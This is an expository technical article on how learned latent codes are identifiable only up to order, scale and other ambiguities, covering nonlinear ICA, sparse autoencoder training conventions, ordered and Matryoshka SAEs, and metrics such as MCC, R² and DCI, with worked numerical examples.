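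The general theorem guarantees slightly less. For other families of distributions, other functions of the hidden numbers replace the squares. With n hidden numbers and k such functions for each, the proof requires nk + 1 suitable values of u. The code can then be recovered up to a permutation and a separate distortion of each axis. In the example, each distortion is only a scaling because the heights are known to be Gaussian with mean zero.

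It also matters how the sessions differ. Suppose only the means change, and every height has variance 1. A learner that has to estimate the means can rotate the code and all the means by 45 degrees, and each session still consists of independent Gaussians with variance 1. But if one session has variances of 4 and 1, the same rotation produces a covariance matrix with rows (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5), so the code's entries are correlated, which rules out the rotation.

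In simulations with five hidden numbers and 40 sessions, the iVAE scored above 0.95 on the mean correlation coefficient, the average absolute correlation between the learned dimensions and the hidden numbers under the best pairing. An ordinary variational autoencoder and two variants designed to separate the dimensions failed to recover the hidden numbers. Khemakhem and colleagues also claimed a version of the theorem for discrete observations, such as black-or-white pixels, but withdrew it after finding an error in the proof.

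### Changing one hidden number at a time

Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations*, need neither independence nor a known family of distributions, so their method also covers balls coupled by a spring. As in the later version for identical balls, the learner compares images taken before and after a push. Push k adds a fixed vector δ_k to the heights. The learner guesses a vector δ̂_k for each push and trains the encoder so that the code changes by exactly that amount. If a is the net effect of rendering and encoding, then

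a(z + δ_k) = a(z) + δ̂_k.

The researchers prove that a(z) = Az + c if the pushes together act in every direction and the function a meets a regularity condition. The regularity condition is needed to exclude codes such as (z₁, z₂ + 0.1 sin(2πz₁)). If each push raises one of the balls by exactly 1 metre, this code also changes by a fixed amount at each push, because the sine repeats every metre, but its second entry depends on both balls.

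Substituting Az + c into the training equation gives Aδ_k = δ̂_k. Suppose one push raises the red ball by 2 metres and another raises the blue ball by 0.5 metres. The learner's estimates need only change one hidden number per push, so they could be (0, 1) for the red ball's push and (3, 0) for the blue ball's. Since A(2, 0) = (0, 1), the first column of A is (0, 0.5). Since A(0, 0.5) = (3, 0), the second column is (6, 0). The learned code is therefore (6z₂, 0.5z₁) + c, which swaps and rescales the heights but doesn't mix them.

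In general, each column of A has a single nonzero entry, equal to the guessed change divided by the true one. Any guesses that each change one dimension and together cover all dimensions fit equally well, so the order and scales are undetermined. The offset c is also undetermined because it cancels when the learner compares two codes.

Training requires knowing how many hidden numbers there are and that each push changes only one. It also requires knowing which images show the same push, because the guess for each push has to work for every scene. It doesn't require knowing which hidden number a push changes or by how much. The earlier training equation, from Mansouri and colleagues, contains the true change δ instead of a guess. If δ were known, then Aδ_k = δ_k would hold for every push, A would be the identity, and only the offset would remain undetermined.

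A learner can fit every image perfectly even if each push changed more than one hidden number. Suppose the two pushes move both balls, by (1, 1) and (1, −1). A learner that guesses (1, 0) and (0, 1) still fits every image, but its code contains half the sum and half the difference of the heights.

If each push moves one ball both sideways and vertically, the method separates the balls but may mix the two coordinates of each. In this case, the method also requires knowing which pushes act on the same ball. Pushes on overlapping sets of hidden numbers can undo this mixing. If some pushes show that a learned dimension depends only on the red ball's two coordinates, and others show that it depends only on the two balls' horizontal positions, then it must depend only on the red ball's horizontal position.

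On images of two, three and four balls, Ahuja and colleagues obtained mean correlation coefficients of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.98 when each push changed one coordinate, and from 0.71 to 0.93 when each push changed two. The theorem assumes that every scene receives every push. In simulations with 20 hidden numbers, the score was 0.99 when this assumption held. When each scene received one random push, the score fell to 0.88 for Gaussian hidden numbers and 0.82 for uniformly distributed ones.

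### What the decoder and the latent distribution both permit

Xi and Bloem-Reddy put several of these results in one framework with a theorem that an ambiguity must be compatible with both the class of decoders and the class of latent distributions. A transformation is compatible with the decoders if it has the form f_b⁻¹∘f_a, where f_a and f_b are two decoders in the class. It is compatible with the latent distributions if it carries one allowed distribution onto another.

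| Decoder | Latent distribution | Remaining ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| linear | a fixed standard Gaussian | rotations and reflections |
| linear | any independent non-Gaussian sources | permutation and rescaling |
| any invertible map | one fixed distribution | usually many nonlinear maps |
| any invertible map | fixed distributions in enough different sessions | none |
| triangular and increasing | one fixed distribution | none |

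The first row is factor analysis, an older statistical method with the same linear form as ICA. It cannot determine the rotation, but it has no scale ambiguity, because its factors are standard Gaussians and rescaling one would change its variance, which the model fixes at 1. ICA learns the distributions of its sources, so it also allows rescaled sources.

Fixing the latent distributions in several sessions can remove every ambiguity, even when the decoder is unrestricted. Suppose the learner sets the variances to 1 and the means of three sessions to (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) before training. An image's density in the session with mean (1, 0), divided by its density in the session with mean (0, 0), is exp(z₁ − ½), because the rendering factor cancels as before. If this ratio is 1.65, the image must have z₁ = 1. Comparing the sessions with means (0, 1) and (0, 0) gives z₂ in the same way.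 For exponential families with K parameters, Xi and Bloem-Reddy's theorem uses K + 1 sessions whose parameters vary in enough directions.

But the order and the units now come from the means the learner chose. The code equals the true heights only if the heights had those distributions, in that order and in those units. Xi and Bloem-Reddy also allow an engineer to learn the distributions from data and freeze them, and they recommend publishing the frozen values. Otherwise, two laboratories could freeze the same distributions in different orders and get different codes.

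The other route to exact recovery restricts the decoder and needs only one session. A triangular decoder makes the first measurement depend only on z₁, the second on z₁ and z₂, and so on, and each measurement must increase with the last latent variable it depends on. Only one such decoder maps a given latent distribution to a given data distribution, so every successful fit yields the same code. This code also depends on a convention, the order of the sensors. Its first entry is a function of the first sensor's reading alone, so reordering the sensors generally gives a different code.

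### Asymmetry in place of labels

If nobody recorded which session each image came from, the learner has only the pooled images, whose heights follow a mixture of Gaussians with one component per session. Wu's theorem covers this setting for decoders made of finitely many affine pieces. Neural networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, have this form.

Each affine rule turns each Gaussian component into another Gaussian, so within a small region of the data the density is a sum of Gaussians. Such a sum can be split into Gaussians in only one way, so two models that fit the same data must produce the same list of Gaussians. Wu also assumes that no two combinations of a rule and a component produce the same Gaussian. At a boundary where exactly one rule begins or ends, all of that rule's Gaussians appear or disappear together, which identifies the matching rule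 in the other model. Applying the learned rule and then undoing the true one gives an affine map from the learned code to the true code.

If two pairs of rules give different affine maps, applying one map and then the inverse of the other carries the mixture onto itself. So if the mixture's only affine symmetry is the identity, every pair gives the same map.

In Wu's example, a single hidden number z comes equally often from two Gaussians with variance 1, centred at −2 and 2. One decoder returns z unchanged. Another flips the sign of z between −1 and 1 and leaves all other values alone. Both decoders are one-to-one, and they produce the same distribution of data because the mixture is symmetric around zero. A learned code could therefore have the wrong sign between −1 and 1 and the right sign elsewhere, which no single change of units would fix. If the two Gaussians had weights of 0.3 and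 0.7, these decoders would produce different distributions of data.

A single affine map can still mix the hidden numbers. To rule this out, Wu assumes that every component has a diagonal covariance matrix, so the heights are independent within each session. Let Σ_r and Σ_s be the covariance matrices of two true components, and Σ′_r and Σ′_s those of the matching learned ones. If A is the matrix of the affine map, then AΣ′_rAᵀ = Σ_r and AΣ′_sAᵀ = Σ_s. Together these give

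DA = AD′, where D = Σ_rΣ_s⁻¹ and D′ = Σ′_rΣ′_s⁻¹.

D and D′ are diagonal matrices whose entries are ratios of variances. The example of balls sinking at different unknown rates led to the same kind of equation, and the same result follows here. If the entries of D all differ, each column of A has only one nonzero entry, and the code is recovered up to permutation, scale and offset.

Diagonal covariances alone are not enough to leave only order and scale undetermined. If the variances are (1, 1) in one session and (4, 4) in the other, the ratio is the same for both balls, and any rotation keeps both covariance matrices diagonal. Variances of (1, 1) and (4, 1) would rule out arbitrary rotations because the ratios differ. The corollary also requires the learned mixture to meet these conditions, so an engineer has to build diagonal covariances into the model.

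The heights can still be correlated overall. Suppose the sessions with variances (1, 1) and (4, 1) are equally common and have means of (0, 0) and (3, 3). The covariance between the heights is then 2.25, because both balls tend to be higher in the same session. This violates ICA's independence assumption. The mixture still meets Wu's conditions on the latent distribution with two unlabelled sessions, because it has no affine symmetry and its variance ratios differ. The iVAE theorem requires five labelled sessions for two Gaussian heights whose means and variances both change.

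Wu's theorem assumes as many measurements as hidden numbers, so it covers two sensors that record two heights but not a camera image with thousands of pixels. With finite data, an almost symmetric mixture can also cause nearly as much trouble as a symmetric one. In a one-dimensional example, Wu calculated how many observations a statistical test needs to distinguish the true decoder from a rival. As a measure of the mixture's asymmetry fell from 0.64 to 0.02, the required number rose from 29 to 29,211.

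## Conventions that fix order and scale during training

When only the order and scale of a model's dimensions are undetermined, both depend on the random starting point unless a further rule fixes them. Engineers therefore often add a convention, a rule that selects one code from each set of equivalent codes. *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), a set of notes on redundancy in network weights, calls the selected code the "canonical" member of its set. Some conventions only select a code, while others also change what the model learns.

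### Hidden units of an ordinary network

The hidden layer of a neural network is a latent code too, since each hidden unit turns the input into one number. A small network with two hidden units computes

y = a₁ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + a₂ReLU(w₂x + b₂).

Suppose the first unit has w₁ = 1, b₁ = −1 and a₁ = 5, and the second has w₂ = 2, b₂ = 0 and a₂ = 1. For x = 3, the hidden code is (2, 6) and the output is 10 + 6 = 16. Swapping the units along with their weights gives the code (6, 2) and the same output. Multiplying w₁ and b₁ by 10 and dividing a₁ by 10 gives the code (20, 6), and the output is still 16.

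Swapping units works whenever all units apply the same function. Rescaling a ReLU unit works because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for every positive c. According to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026), a layer of d ReLU units has d free scale factors and d! orders, while sigmoid and tanh units can't be rescaled. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) note in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* that a tanh unit can flip its sign, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), and that a linear layer can be transformed by any invertible matrix.

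These freedoms arise in the same way as the equivariances of a known mechanism. A change to the hidden code is harmless if applying it before the activation function gives the same result as applying it after. For ReLU, this rules out linear mixing. If a new unit combined two old ones with weights p and q, then

p·ReLU(z₁) + q·ReLU(z₂) = ReLU(pz₁ + qz₂)

would have to hold for all z₁ and z₂. Setting z = (1, 0) and then (0, 1) shows that neither p nor q is negative. Setting z = (1, −1) gives p = ReLU(p − q), so if p is positive, q must be zero. Each new unit is therefore a positive multiple of one old unit.

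Networks with more units than they need can be changed in further ways without altering the function they compute. An engineer can replace a unit with two copies that each have half the outgoing weight, or add units whose outputs cancel. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, prove that a broad class of such changes affects the hidden code only by adding, duplicating and rescaling features. Even so, they found that two ReLU networks that compute exactly the same function can have almost uncorrelated inner products between the hidden codes of different inputs, a common measure of how similarly a network represents those inputs.

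Theiss and colleagues also give conditions under which choosing the version with the smallest norm determines these inner products. This choice also affects scale. For example, if a unit has an incoming weight of 1, an outgoing weight of 4 and no bias, the squares of its weights add up to 17. Doubling the first weight and halving the second gives 2 and 2, whose squares add up to 8, the smallest possible sum for two weights whose product is 4. A unit whose weights multiply to 1 would get weights of 1 and 1. Under this convention, units that contribute more to the output also have larger hidden values. Without such a convention, whether a hidden value is 2 or 20 depends on the chosen weights and not on the learned function. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) draws this distinction for any quantity that changes while the function stays the same.

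### The exact symmetry of a sparse autoencoder

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to interpret the activation vector x, the list of numbers that one layer of a network produces for one input, such as a word in a text. An SAE approximates x by adding up a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Feature i has an encoder row wᵢ, a bias bᵢ and a decoder direction dᵢ, and the model computes

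fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)
x̂ = f₁d₁ + … + f_K d_K + b₀,

where fᵢ is the feature's coefficient, K is the size of the dictionary and b₀ is a constant vector.

Reordering the features, each with its row, bias and direction, changes only the order of the terms in the sum. Multiplying wᵢ and bᵢ by a positive number c and dividing dᵢ by c rescales feature i. Its coefficient changes from fᵢ to cfᵢ, but the feature still adds (cfᵢ)(dᵢ/c) = fᵢdᵢ. With c = 0.1, for example, a coefficient of 4 on a direction of length 1 becomes 0.4 on a direction of length 10. The number of active features stays the same.

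Coefficients can't be negative, so c can't be either. This rules out the sign flip that independent component analysis allows, and it makes a direction and its opposite two different features. For example, suppose an activation vector moves along a line as a ball rises above or sinks below its average height. An SAE centred on the activation at average height would need one feature for each half of the line.

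### How training rules treat scale

SAE training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus, in most versions, a penalty for using too many features. The table compares the penalties for the two equivalent descriptions above, leaving out the constant λ that sets the penalty's strength.

| Training rule | Coefficient 4, length 1 | Coefficient 0.4, length 10 | Scale left free |
|---|---|---|---|
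| Sum of coefficients (L1), free lengths | 4 | 0.4 | none, but no best value exists |
| Sum of coefficients (L1), unit lengths | 4 | not allowed | none |
| Sum of coefficient times length | 4 | 4 | one factor per feature |
| Number of active features (L0) | 1 | 1 | one factor per feature |
| TopK selection, free lengths | no penalty | no penalty | one common factor |

In the first row, the penalty falls tenfold each time the coefficients shrink tenfold and the directions grow to match. The reconstruction stays the same, so training can push the penalty towards zero without making the code sparser. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, prevent this by keeping every decoder direction at length 1. A coefficient of 4 then means the feature adds a vector of length 4.

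Unit lengths fix the scale, but the L1 penalty still biases the coefficients. If a feature should add a vector of length a and nothing else is active, training minimises (a − f)² + λf, where f is the feature's coefficient. The minimum is at f = a − λ/2, so with λ = 1, true sizes of 4 and 1 become 3.5 and 0.5, and their ratio rises from 4 to 7. Rescaling both coefficients cannot restore the ratio, because the penalty subtracts the same amount from each. Two SAEs with unit-length directions but different values of λ can therefore give different relative sizes.

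The AI company Anthropic adopted the third rule in the April issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Apart from averaging over the data, its loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖,

where ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of the direction. Rescaling by c multiplies fᵢ by c and divides ‖dᵢ‖ by c, so the loss doesn't change. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, call this penalty the reparameterisation-invariant L1. It leaves each feature's length free, and the final value depends on the starting length and the path that training takes. After training, Anthropic's researchers multiply each encoder row and bias by its decoder length and divide the direction by the same number. This changes 0.4 on length 10 into 4 on length 1, and since the model's output stays the same, the convention only selects.

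The loss in the January issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) has the same symmetry. In this version, a coefficient is zero unless it exceeds the feature's threshold θᵢ. With the constant that the researchers used, the loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ_S Σᵢ tanh(4fᵢ‖dᵢ‖) + λ_P Σᵢ ReLU(θᵢ − fᵢ)‖dᵢ‖.

The last term slightly penalises inactive features so that fewer of them stop working altogether. Rescaling leaves all three terms unchanged if θᵢ is also multiplied by c. The published recipe for returning to unit lengths lists the encoder rows, biases and directions but omits the thresholds. If a feature's direction has length 10 and its threshold is 0.3, the new threshold must be 3, or the feature will activate on inputs where it was previously inactive.

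The tanh term is about 0.38 for a contribution of length 0.1 and almost exactly 1 for any contribution longer than 1, so it is close to a count of active features and shrinks large coefficients very little. The loss doesn't depend on c, but the training steps do. Part of a threshold's training signal comes from the jump in the coefficient, and only inputs within a window of width 2 around the threshold contribute to it. Rescaling the feature doesn't change this width.

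TopK selection, used in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), keeps the k largest coefficients for each input and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. Because it compares features with each other, their relative scale matters. Suppose k = 1 and two features with perpendicular directions of length 1 reconstruct an input exactly with coefficients of 4 and 3. The model keeps the first feature, leaving a squared error of 9. Doubling the second feature's encoder row and bias and halving its direction changes the coefficients to 4 and 6. The model now keeps the second feature, which still adds a vector of length 3, and the squared error rises to 16.

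Scaling all features by the same factor does not change which ones TopK selects, but scaling them by different factors can, so features that compete for selection have to share a unit. Gao and colleagues describe unit-length directions as necessary for L1 but optional for TopK, though they kept them for TopK because doing so slightly reduced the error. The choice has to be made before training because converting a trained TopK model to unit lengths can change which features it selects.

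The unit of a coefficient also depends on how the activation vectors are scaled. Anthropic's researchers multiply the whole dataset by one constant so that the average length of a vector is √n, where n is the number of entries in each vector. Gao and colleagues subtract the mean of each vector's entries and then scale the vector to length 1, so a coefficient in their model measures a feature's contribution relative to the length of that input. If two inputs have lengths of 10 and 20 after the subtraction, and a feature adds a vector of length 4 to each, its coefficients are 0.4 and 0.2. No single constant converts coefficients from one convention to the other, because the factor differs from input to input.

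### Ordering by explained variance

None of these rules determines which feature comes first. The oldest convention for order is principal component analysis (PCA), which ranks perpendicular directions by how much of the data's variance they capture. In the example of two balls coupled by a spring, PCA put the sum of the heights first and their difference second.

PCA orders components by variance, so the order depends on the units of measurement. Suppose two sensors record the heights of a red ball and a blue ball, which vary independently with variances of 4 and 1 square metres. PCA lists red first. If the blue ball's sensor records centimetres instead, its variance becomes 10,000 and blue comes first. A new sample can also reverse the order when the variances are nearly equal.

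A linear autoencoder, which encodes and decodes with one matrix each, finds the same directions as PCA but can mix them in any invertible way. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (Bao, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) shows how penalties on the weights reduce this freedom. An equal penalty on the squared weights of every dimension still allows rotations and reflections. With unequal penalties, the loss is lowest when the direction with the most variance is in the dimension with the smallest penalty, and only sign flips remain. The penalties also shrink the code. If dimension i has penalty λᵢ and its direction has variance σᵢ², the best encoder multiplies that direction by √(1 − λᵢ/σᵢ²), which is about 0.87 for a variance of 4 and a penalty of 1.

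The "eventually" in the title refers to training time. Bao and colleagues found that the reconstruction error falls quickly, but the code turns towards the ordered axes very slowly, and even more slowly when it has more dimensions. The error hardly changes while the code turns, so an engineer who stops training when the error levels off may have a good reconstruction from dimensions that don't yet follow the convention. Bao and colleagues also designed an update rule that turns the axes directly, which was much faster.

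Nested dropout orders the dimensions of a code by randomly truncating it during training. In *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout* (Rippel, Gelbart and Adams, 2014), each training step draws a random position b, deletes every dimension after it and reconstructs the input from the rest. The loss averages the reconstruction error over these truncations. The first dimension must therefore be useful for reconstruction by itself, the second only in combination with the first, and so on. For a linear autoencoder with orthonormal decoder directions, Rippel and colleagues prove that the optimal solution is PCA with components in order of decreasing variance. The signs remain free because flipping a direction and its coefficients together leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

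Training must have some chance of cutting between every pair of adjacent dimensions. If it never cuts between the second and third, those two dimensions always appear or disappear together and can trade places. Rare cuts also cause problems. In one of the researchers' examples with 100 dimensions, the chance of drawing a position beyond 50 was about 0.005, so the later dimensions hardly trained. Their remedy, unit sweeping, freezes each dimension once it has settled and continues training the rest.

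### Matryoshka and Ordered SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, brought nested training to SAEs to keep specific features from taking over part of a general one, which can happen in a large dictionary. For example, a feature for female words may stop responding to "Lily" once a separate feature for that name exists. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct the input from the first m₁ features alone, from the first m₂ alone, and so on up to the full dictionary. The early features therefore have to be useful without the later ones, which favours general features.

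With fixed cuts, nesting orders groups of features but not the features within a group. Four features with a cut after the second have 2! × 2! = 4 equivalent orders instead of 24. Bussmann and colleagues also tried drawing new cuts at random for each batch. This can eventually separate any two features if every cut is possible. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that neither nesting nor the generality of early features guarantees that the same features will appear again in another run.

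In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) combined TopK selection with nested dropout over every position. They tested these Ordered SAEs on 80-dimensional synthetic vectors, each a sum of 5 out of 100 known directions. Some directions occurred much more often than others, and these frequencies defined the true order. The researchers paired learned directions with true ones to maximise total similarity, then measured recovery as the average cosine similarity of the pairs and order agreement as the rank correlation of their positions. The rank correlation is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

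| Model | Order agreement | Recovery | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAE | 0.016 | 0.479 | 0.0257 |
| Matryoshka, fixed cuts | 0.119 | 0.502 | 0.0339 |
| Matryoshka, random cuts | 0.054 | 0.480 | 0.0309 |
| Ordered SAE | 0.734 | 0.814 | 0.0073 |

The plain SAE has no convention for order, so its order agreement is as expected. Its recovery score is harder to interpret because of the error in the last column. A plain SAE can represent anything an Ordered SAE can, so its best possible error is at least as low. Its actual error was more than three times as high, so its training must have stopped well short of the best solution. The Ordered SAE's higher recovery may therefore come from easier training and not from the order itself.

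A second synthetic test, with 32 true directions and 3 active at a time, supports this reading. When all directions were about equally common, recovery was about 0.9 for Ordered, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs. The convention improved order agreement, which was about 0.5 for the Ordered SAE, but did not improve the features. The Ordered SAE also had higher reconstruction error than the plain and TopK models.

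Results on Gemma-2 2B, a small language model from Google, were mixed. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 features from nine random starting points and compared every pair of runs. The order agreement of the Ordered SAEs almost reached 0.8. For Matryoshka SAEs with fixed cuts, it was near zero within the first group of 128 features and around 0.5 beyond it. But averaged over the whole dictionary, the matched directions of the Ordered SAEs were less similar than those of Matryoshka SAEs with either fixed or random cuts. The Ordered SAEs had more similar directions only among the early features, and their advantage over random cuts disappeared somewhere between the first 1,024 and 2,048 features. They also had slightly higher reconstruction error, so the researchers compared models at similar levels of error.

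A rank correlation of 0.8 doesn't imply a precise order. If two runs agreed only on which features belong in the first half of the list, with a random order within each half, the correlation would be about 0.75. Shared starting values can also inflate the figure. On the smaller model Pythia-70M, Ordered SAEs that started from the same random values but trained on different texts had an order agreement close to 1. Wang and colleagues suspect that the later features in these SAEs had barely moved from their starting values.

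### Frequency or explained error

Wang and colleagues also state a theorem about the order their loss produces. Suppose that every input is a sum of at most m true directions, each of length 1 and weighted by a nonnegative coefficient, and that any 2m of the directions are linearly independent. Then, according to the theorem, the best Ordered SAE recovers the true directions exactly, in order from most to least frequently active.

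Two perpendicular directions, A and B, are enough to test this. Suppose they are never active together, so m = 1. A is active on 60 per cent of inputs with a coefficient of 1, and B on the other 40 per cent with a coefficient of 2. All the assumptions hold, and the theorem puts A first because it is active more often.

With both features kept, the error is zero in either order, so only the cut after the first feature matters. If A comes first, the cut removes B and leaves an average squared error of 0.4 × 2² = 1.6. If B comes first, the cut removes A and leaves 0.6 × 1² = 0.6. No other single direction gives an error below 0.6, because the average square is largest along B. The best solution therefore puts B first, however often training makes the cut.

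The order follows the error that each feature removes, which here is its frequency multiplied by its average squared coefficient. The mistake is in the last step of the proof. The earlier steps establish that the learned features equal the true ones up to order and scale, but the last step then ranks them by frequency, which nothing in the loss requires. The researchers' main synthetic test couldn't reveal the problem because all its coefficients came from the same distribution, so the more frequent features also tended to remove more error.

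When directions overlap, the loss may not favour the true features. Suppose the directions are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), each active alone on half the inputs with a coefficient of 1, and training uses one feature half the time and both features the other half. The true features give an error of 0.5 when one is used and 0 when both are, which averages to 0.25. A single feature halfway between them, about (0.95, 0.32), can describe every input with an error of 0.1, whether or not the second feature is used. This feature gives a lower loss, although it matches neither true direction.

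In the linear case, nested dropout doesn't reduce accuracy at full length, because PCA is the best solution at every cut. A sparse code may have to give up some accuracy at full length to do better when cut short, which may partly explain why Ordered SAEs reconstructed less well on Gemma-2 2B. An engineer who only needs a reproducible order can avoid this loss by training a plain SAE and sorting its features afterwards, by frequency or any other measure. Sorting can't make two runs learn the same features, though, because it only reorders them.

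A change in the data can also change a feature's index, even if the features stay the same. If A were active on 90 per cent of inputs and B on 10 per cent, with the same coefficients as before, A would remove a squared error of 0.9 and B would remove 0.4, so A would come first. Position 1 in this example means only that a feature removes the most squared error on the training data. Similarly, a coefficient of 4 on a unit-length direction means only that the feature adds a vector of length 4. It does not measure how strongly that vector affects the network's output.

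## How to test whether two codes differ only by order and scale

Because order and units are arbitrary, comparing two codes position by position doesn't reliably show whether they are equivalent. The usual score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which several of the experiments above used. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning from 2020 to 2025. Of these, 25 relied on MCC, nine on the R² score and two on the DCI score.

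### Computing the mean correlation coefficient

Suppose a green ball on its own track joins the red and blue ones, so the true code is (z₁, z₂, z₃). An encoder returns (−z₃, 100z₁, z₂). It lists the green ball first and measures its height downwards, then gives the red height in centimetres and the blue height in metres. The true heights are slightly correlated, with correlations of 0.3 for red and blue, 0.1 for red and green, and 0.2 for blue and green.

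The appendix of *ICE-BeeM* (2020) sets out the procedure, which starts with the correlation between every true dimension and every learned one:

| | Learned 1 | Learned 2 | Learned 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | −0.1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Blue | −0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Green | −1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

We then drop the signs, find the one-to-one pairing with the largest total, and average its three values. The best pairing matches red with 2, blue with 3 and green with 1. Its total is 3, so the MCC is 1. The other five pairings have totals between 0.6 and 1.6.

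A correlation compares standardised values, so units and offsets don't affect it. A sign flip reverses its sign, which is why the green ball has a correlation of −1. Taking absolute values removes the sign. Without that step, the correct pairing would average only 0.33 and tie with two wrong ones. Searching over pairings then accounts for differences in order.

The number of possible pairings grows from six for three dimensions to about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for 20, which is too many to check one by one. Picking the largest correlation first is quick but can miss the best pairing. Suppose one true dimension has absolute correlations of 0.9 and 0.8 with two learned ones, and another has 0.8 and 0.1 with the same two. Starting with 0.9 leaves 0.1 for the other pair, a total of 1.0, while the best pairing gives 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6.

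The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the lowest total cost without trying them all, using a cost such as 1 minus the absolute correlation. In this example the costs are (0.1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9). Subtracting the smallest cost in each row leaves (0, 0.1) and (0, 0.7), and doing the same for each column leaves (0, 0) and (0, 0.6). These subtractions lower the cost of every complete pairing by the same amount, so they don't change which one is best. The second row now has a zero only in the first column, which leaves the second column for the first row and gives a total absolute correlation of 1.6. If the zeros don't allow a complete pairing, the algorithm adjusts the costs until they do. According to *Many-Speakers Single Channel Speech Separation with Optimal Permutation Training* (2021), Harold Kuhn proposed the method in 1955 and James Munkres reviewed it in 1957. Its running time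 now grows with the cube of the number of dimensions.

If the learned code has more dimensions than the true one, the definition in *CausalVerse* (2025) pairs each true dimension with a different learned one and ignores the rest. Some researchers drop the requirement that the partners differ. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes MCC as the average of each concept's highest correlation with any learned dimension. Dropping the requirement can double the score. Suppose a code has two dimensions, one the sum of two independent heights with equal variance and the other noise. Each height has a correlation of 0.71 with the sum, so the version without one-to-one matching gives 0.71. One-to-one matching gives about 0.35, because only one height can be paired with the sum.

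The same calculation can compare two learned codes when the true code is unknown, and *ICE-BeeM* uses it to compare training runs on photographs. In both cases, the same matching must apply to the whole dataset, except where interchangeable objects require a new matching for each image.

### What the other scores allow

To compute linear R², an analyst predicts each true dimension from a weighted sum of the learned ones plus a constant, and reports the share of variance the predictions explain. If the true dimensions are two heights and the learned ones are their sum and difference, R² is still perfect. The score therefore tests recovery up to an invertible linear map and can't detect linear mixing.

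*Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021) trained two encoders on images of a coloured object, rendered from ten hidden numbers that set the object's position and rotation, the colours and the lighting. The encoders had nearly the same R², 96.7 and 96.4 per cent, but their MCCs were 98.3 and 54.9 per cent. The first encoder had to keep its codes inside a box, while the second could use unlimited space. Rotating the codes didn't change the distances used in the training objective. But most rotations would push codes out of the box, which probably explains why the first encoder's axes lined up with the true ones.

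Rank correlation replaces each value with its position in the sorted data. If heights of 1, 2 and 3 metres appear in the code as 1, 8 and 27, their ordinary correlation with the true heights is 0.97, but their rank correlation is 1. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) computes MCC with rank correlation. A continuous invertible function on an interval always rises or always falls, so this MCC tests recovery up to order and a separate continuous, invertible distortion of each axis. MCC with ordinary correlation doesn't test this. *ICE-BeeM* describes it as invariant to component-wise transformations and uses squaring as an example, but a variable that is symmetric around zero has a correlation of 0 with its square.

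DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. An analyst trains a model, called a probe, to predict each hidden number from the learned code, and records how much each learned dimension contributes to each prediction. If pᵢⱼ is the share of dimension i's contributions that goes to hidden number j, and there are K hidden numbers, the disentanglement of dimension i is

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log_K pᵢⱼ.

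A dimension's disentanglement is 1 if it helps to predict only one hidden number, and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. In the mixed code (a, b) = (z₁ + 0.5z₂, 0.5z₁ + z₂), solving for z₁ gives (4a − 2b)/3, so a contributes twice as much as b. For z₂ the roles are reversed. The shares for a are therefore ⅔ for z₁ and ⅓ for z₂, and its disentanglement is only 0.08.

The table compares the scores on three codes for two independent standard Gaussian heights. The last column uses the mixed code (a, b), and DCI uses a linear probe.

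| Score | Differences it should allow | Reordered and rescaled | Each entry cubed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | order, scale, sign, offset | 1 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| MCC with ranks | order, monotone distortion of each axis | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Linear R² | any invertible linear map, offset | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| DCI disentanglement | order, invertible distortion of each axis | 1 | 1 | 0.08 |

Disentanglement alone doesn't establish recovery. Completeness measures whether one learned dimension is enough to predict each hidden number, and informativeness measures how good the predictions are. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) prove in *DCI-ES* that if the two codes have the same number of dimensions and all three scores are 1 with a linear probe, recovery is up to order and sign, provided every dimension has variance 1. If the scores are 1 with a suitable nonlinear probe, recovery is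 up to order and a distortion of each axis. Mueller and colleagues found high disentanglement but low completeness in sparse autoencoders, since most features tracked one concept but each concept involved several features.

### Testing the scores on codes with known answers

Joshi and colleagues tested the scores without training any encoders. They drew hidden numbers at random, transformed them by a known rule and scored the result, so any error had to come from the score. No score passed all four of their tests, which covered correlated hidden numbers, missing ones, extra dimensions and random codes.

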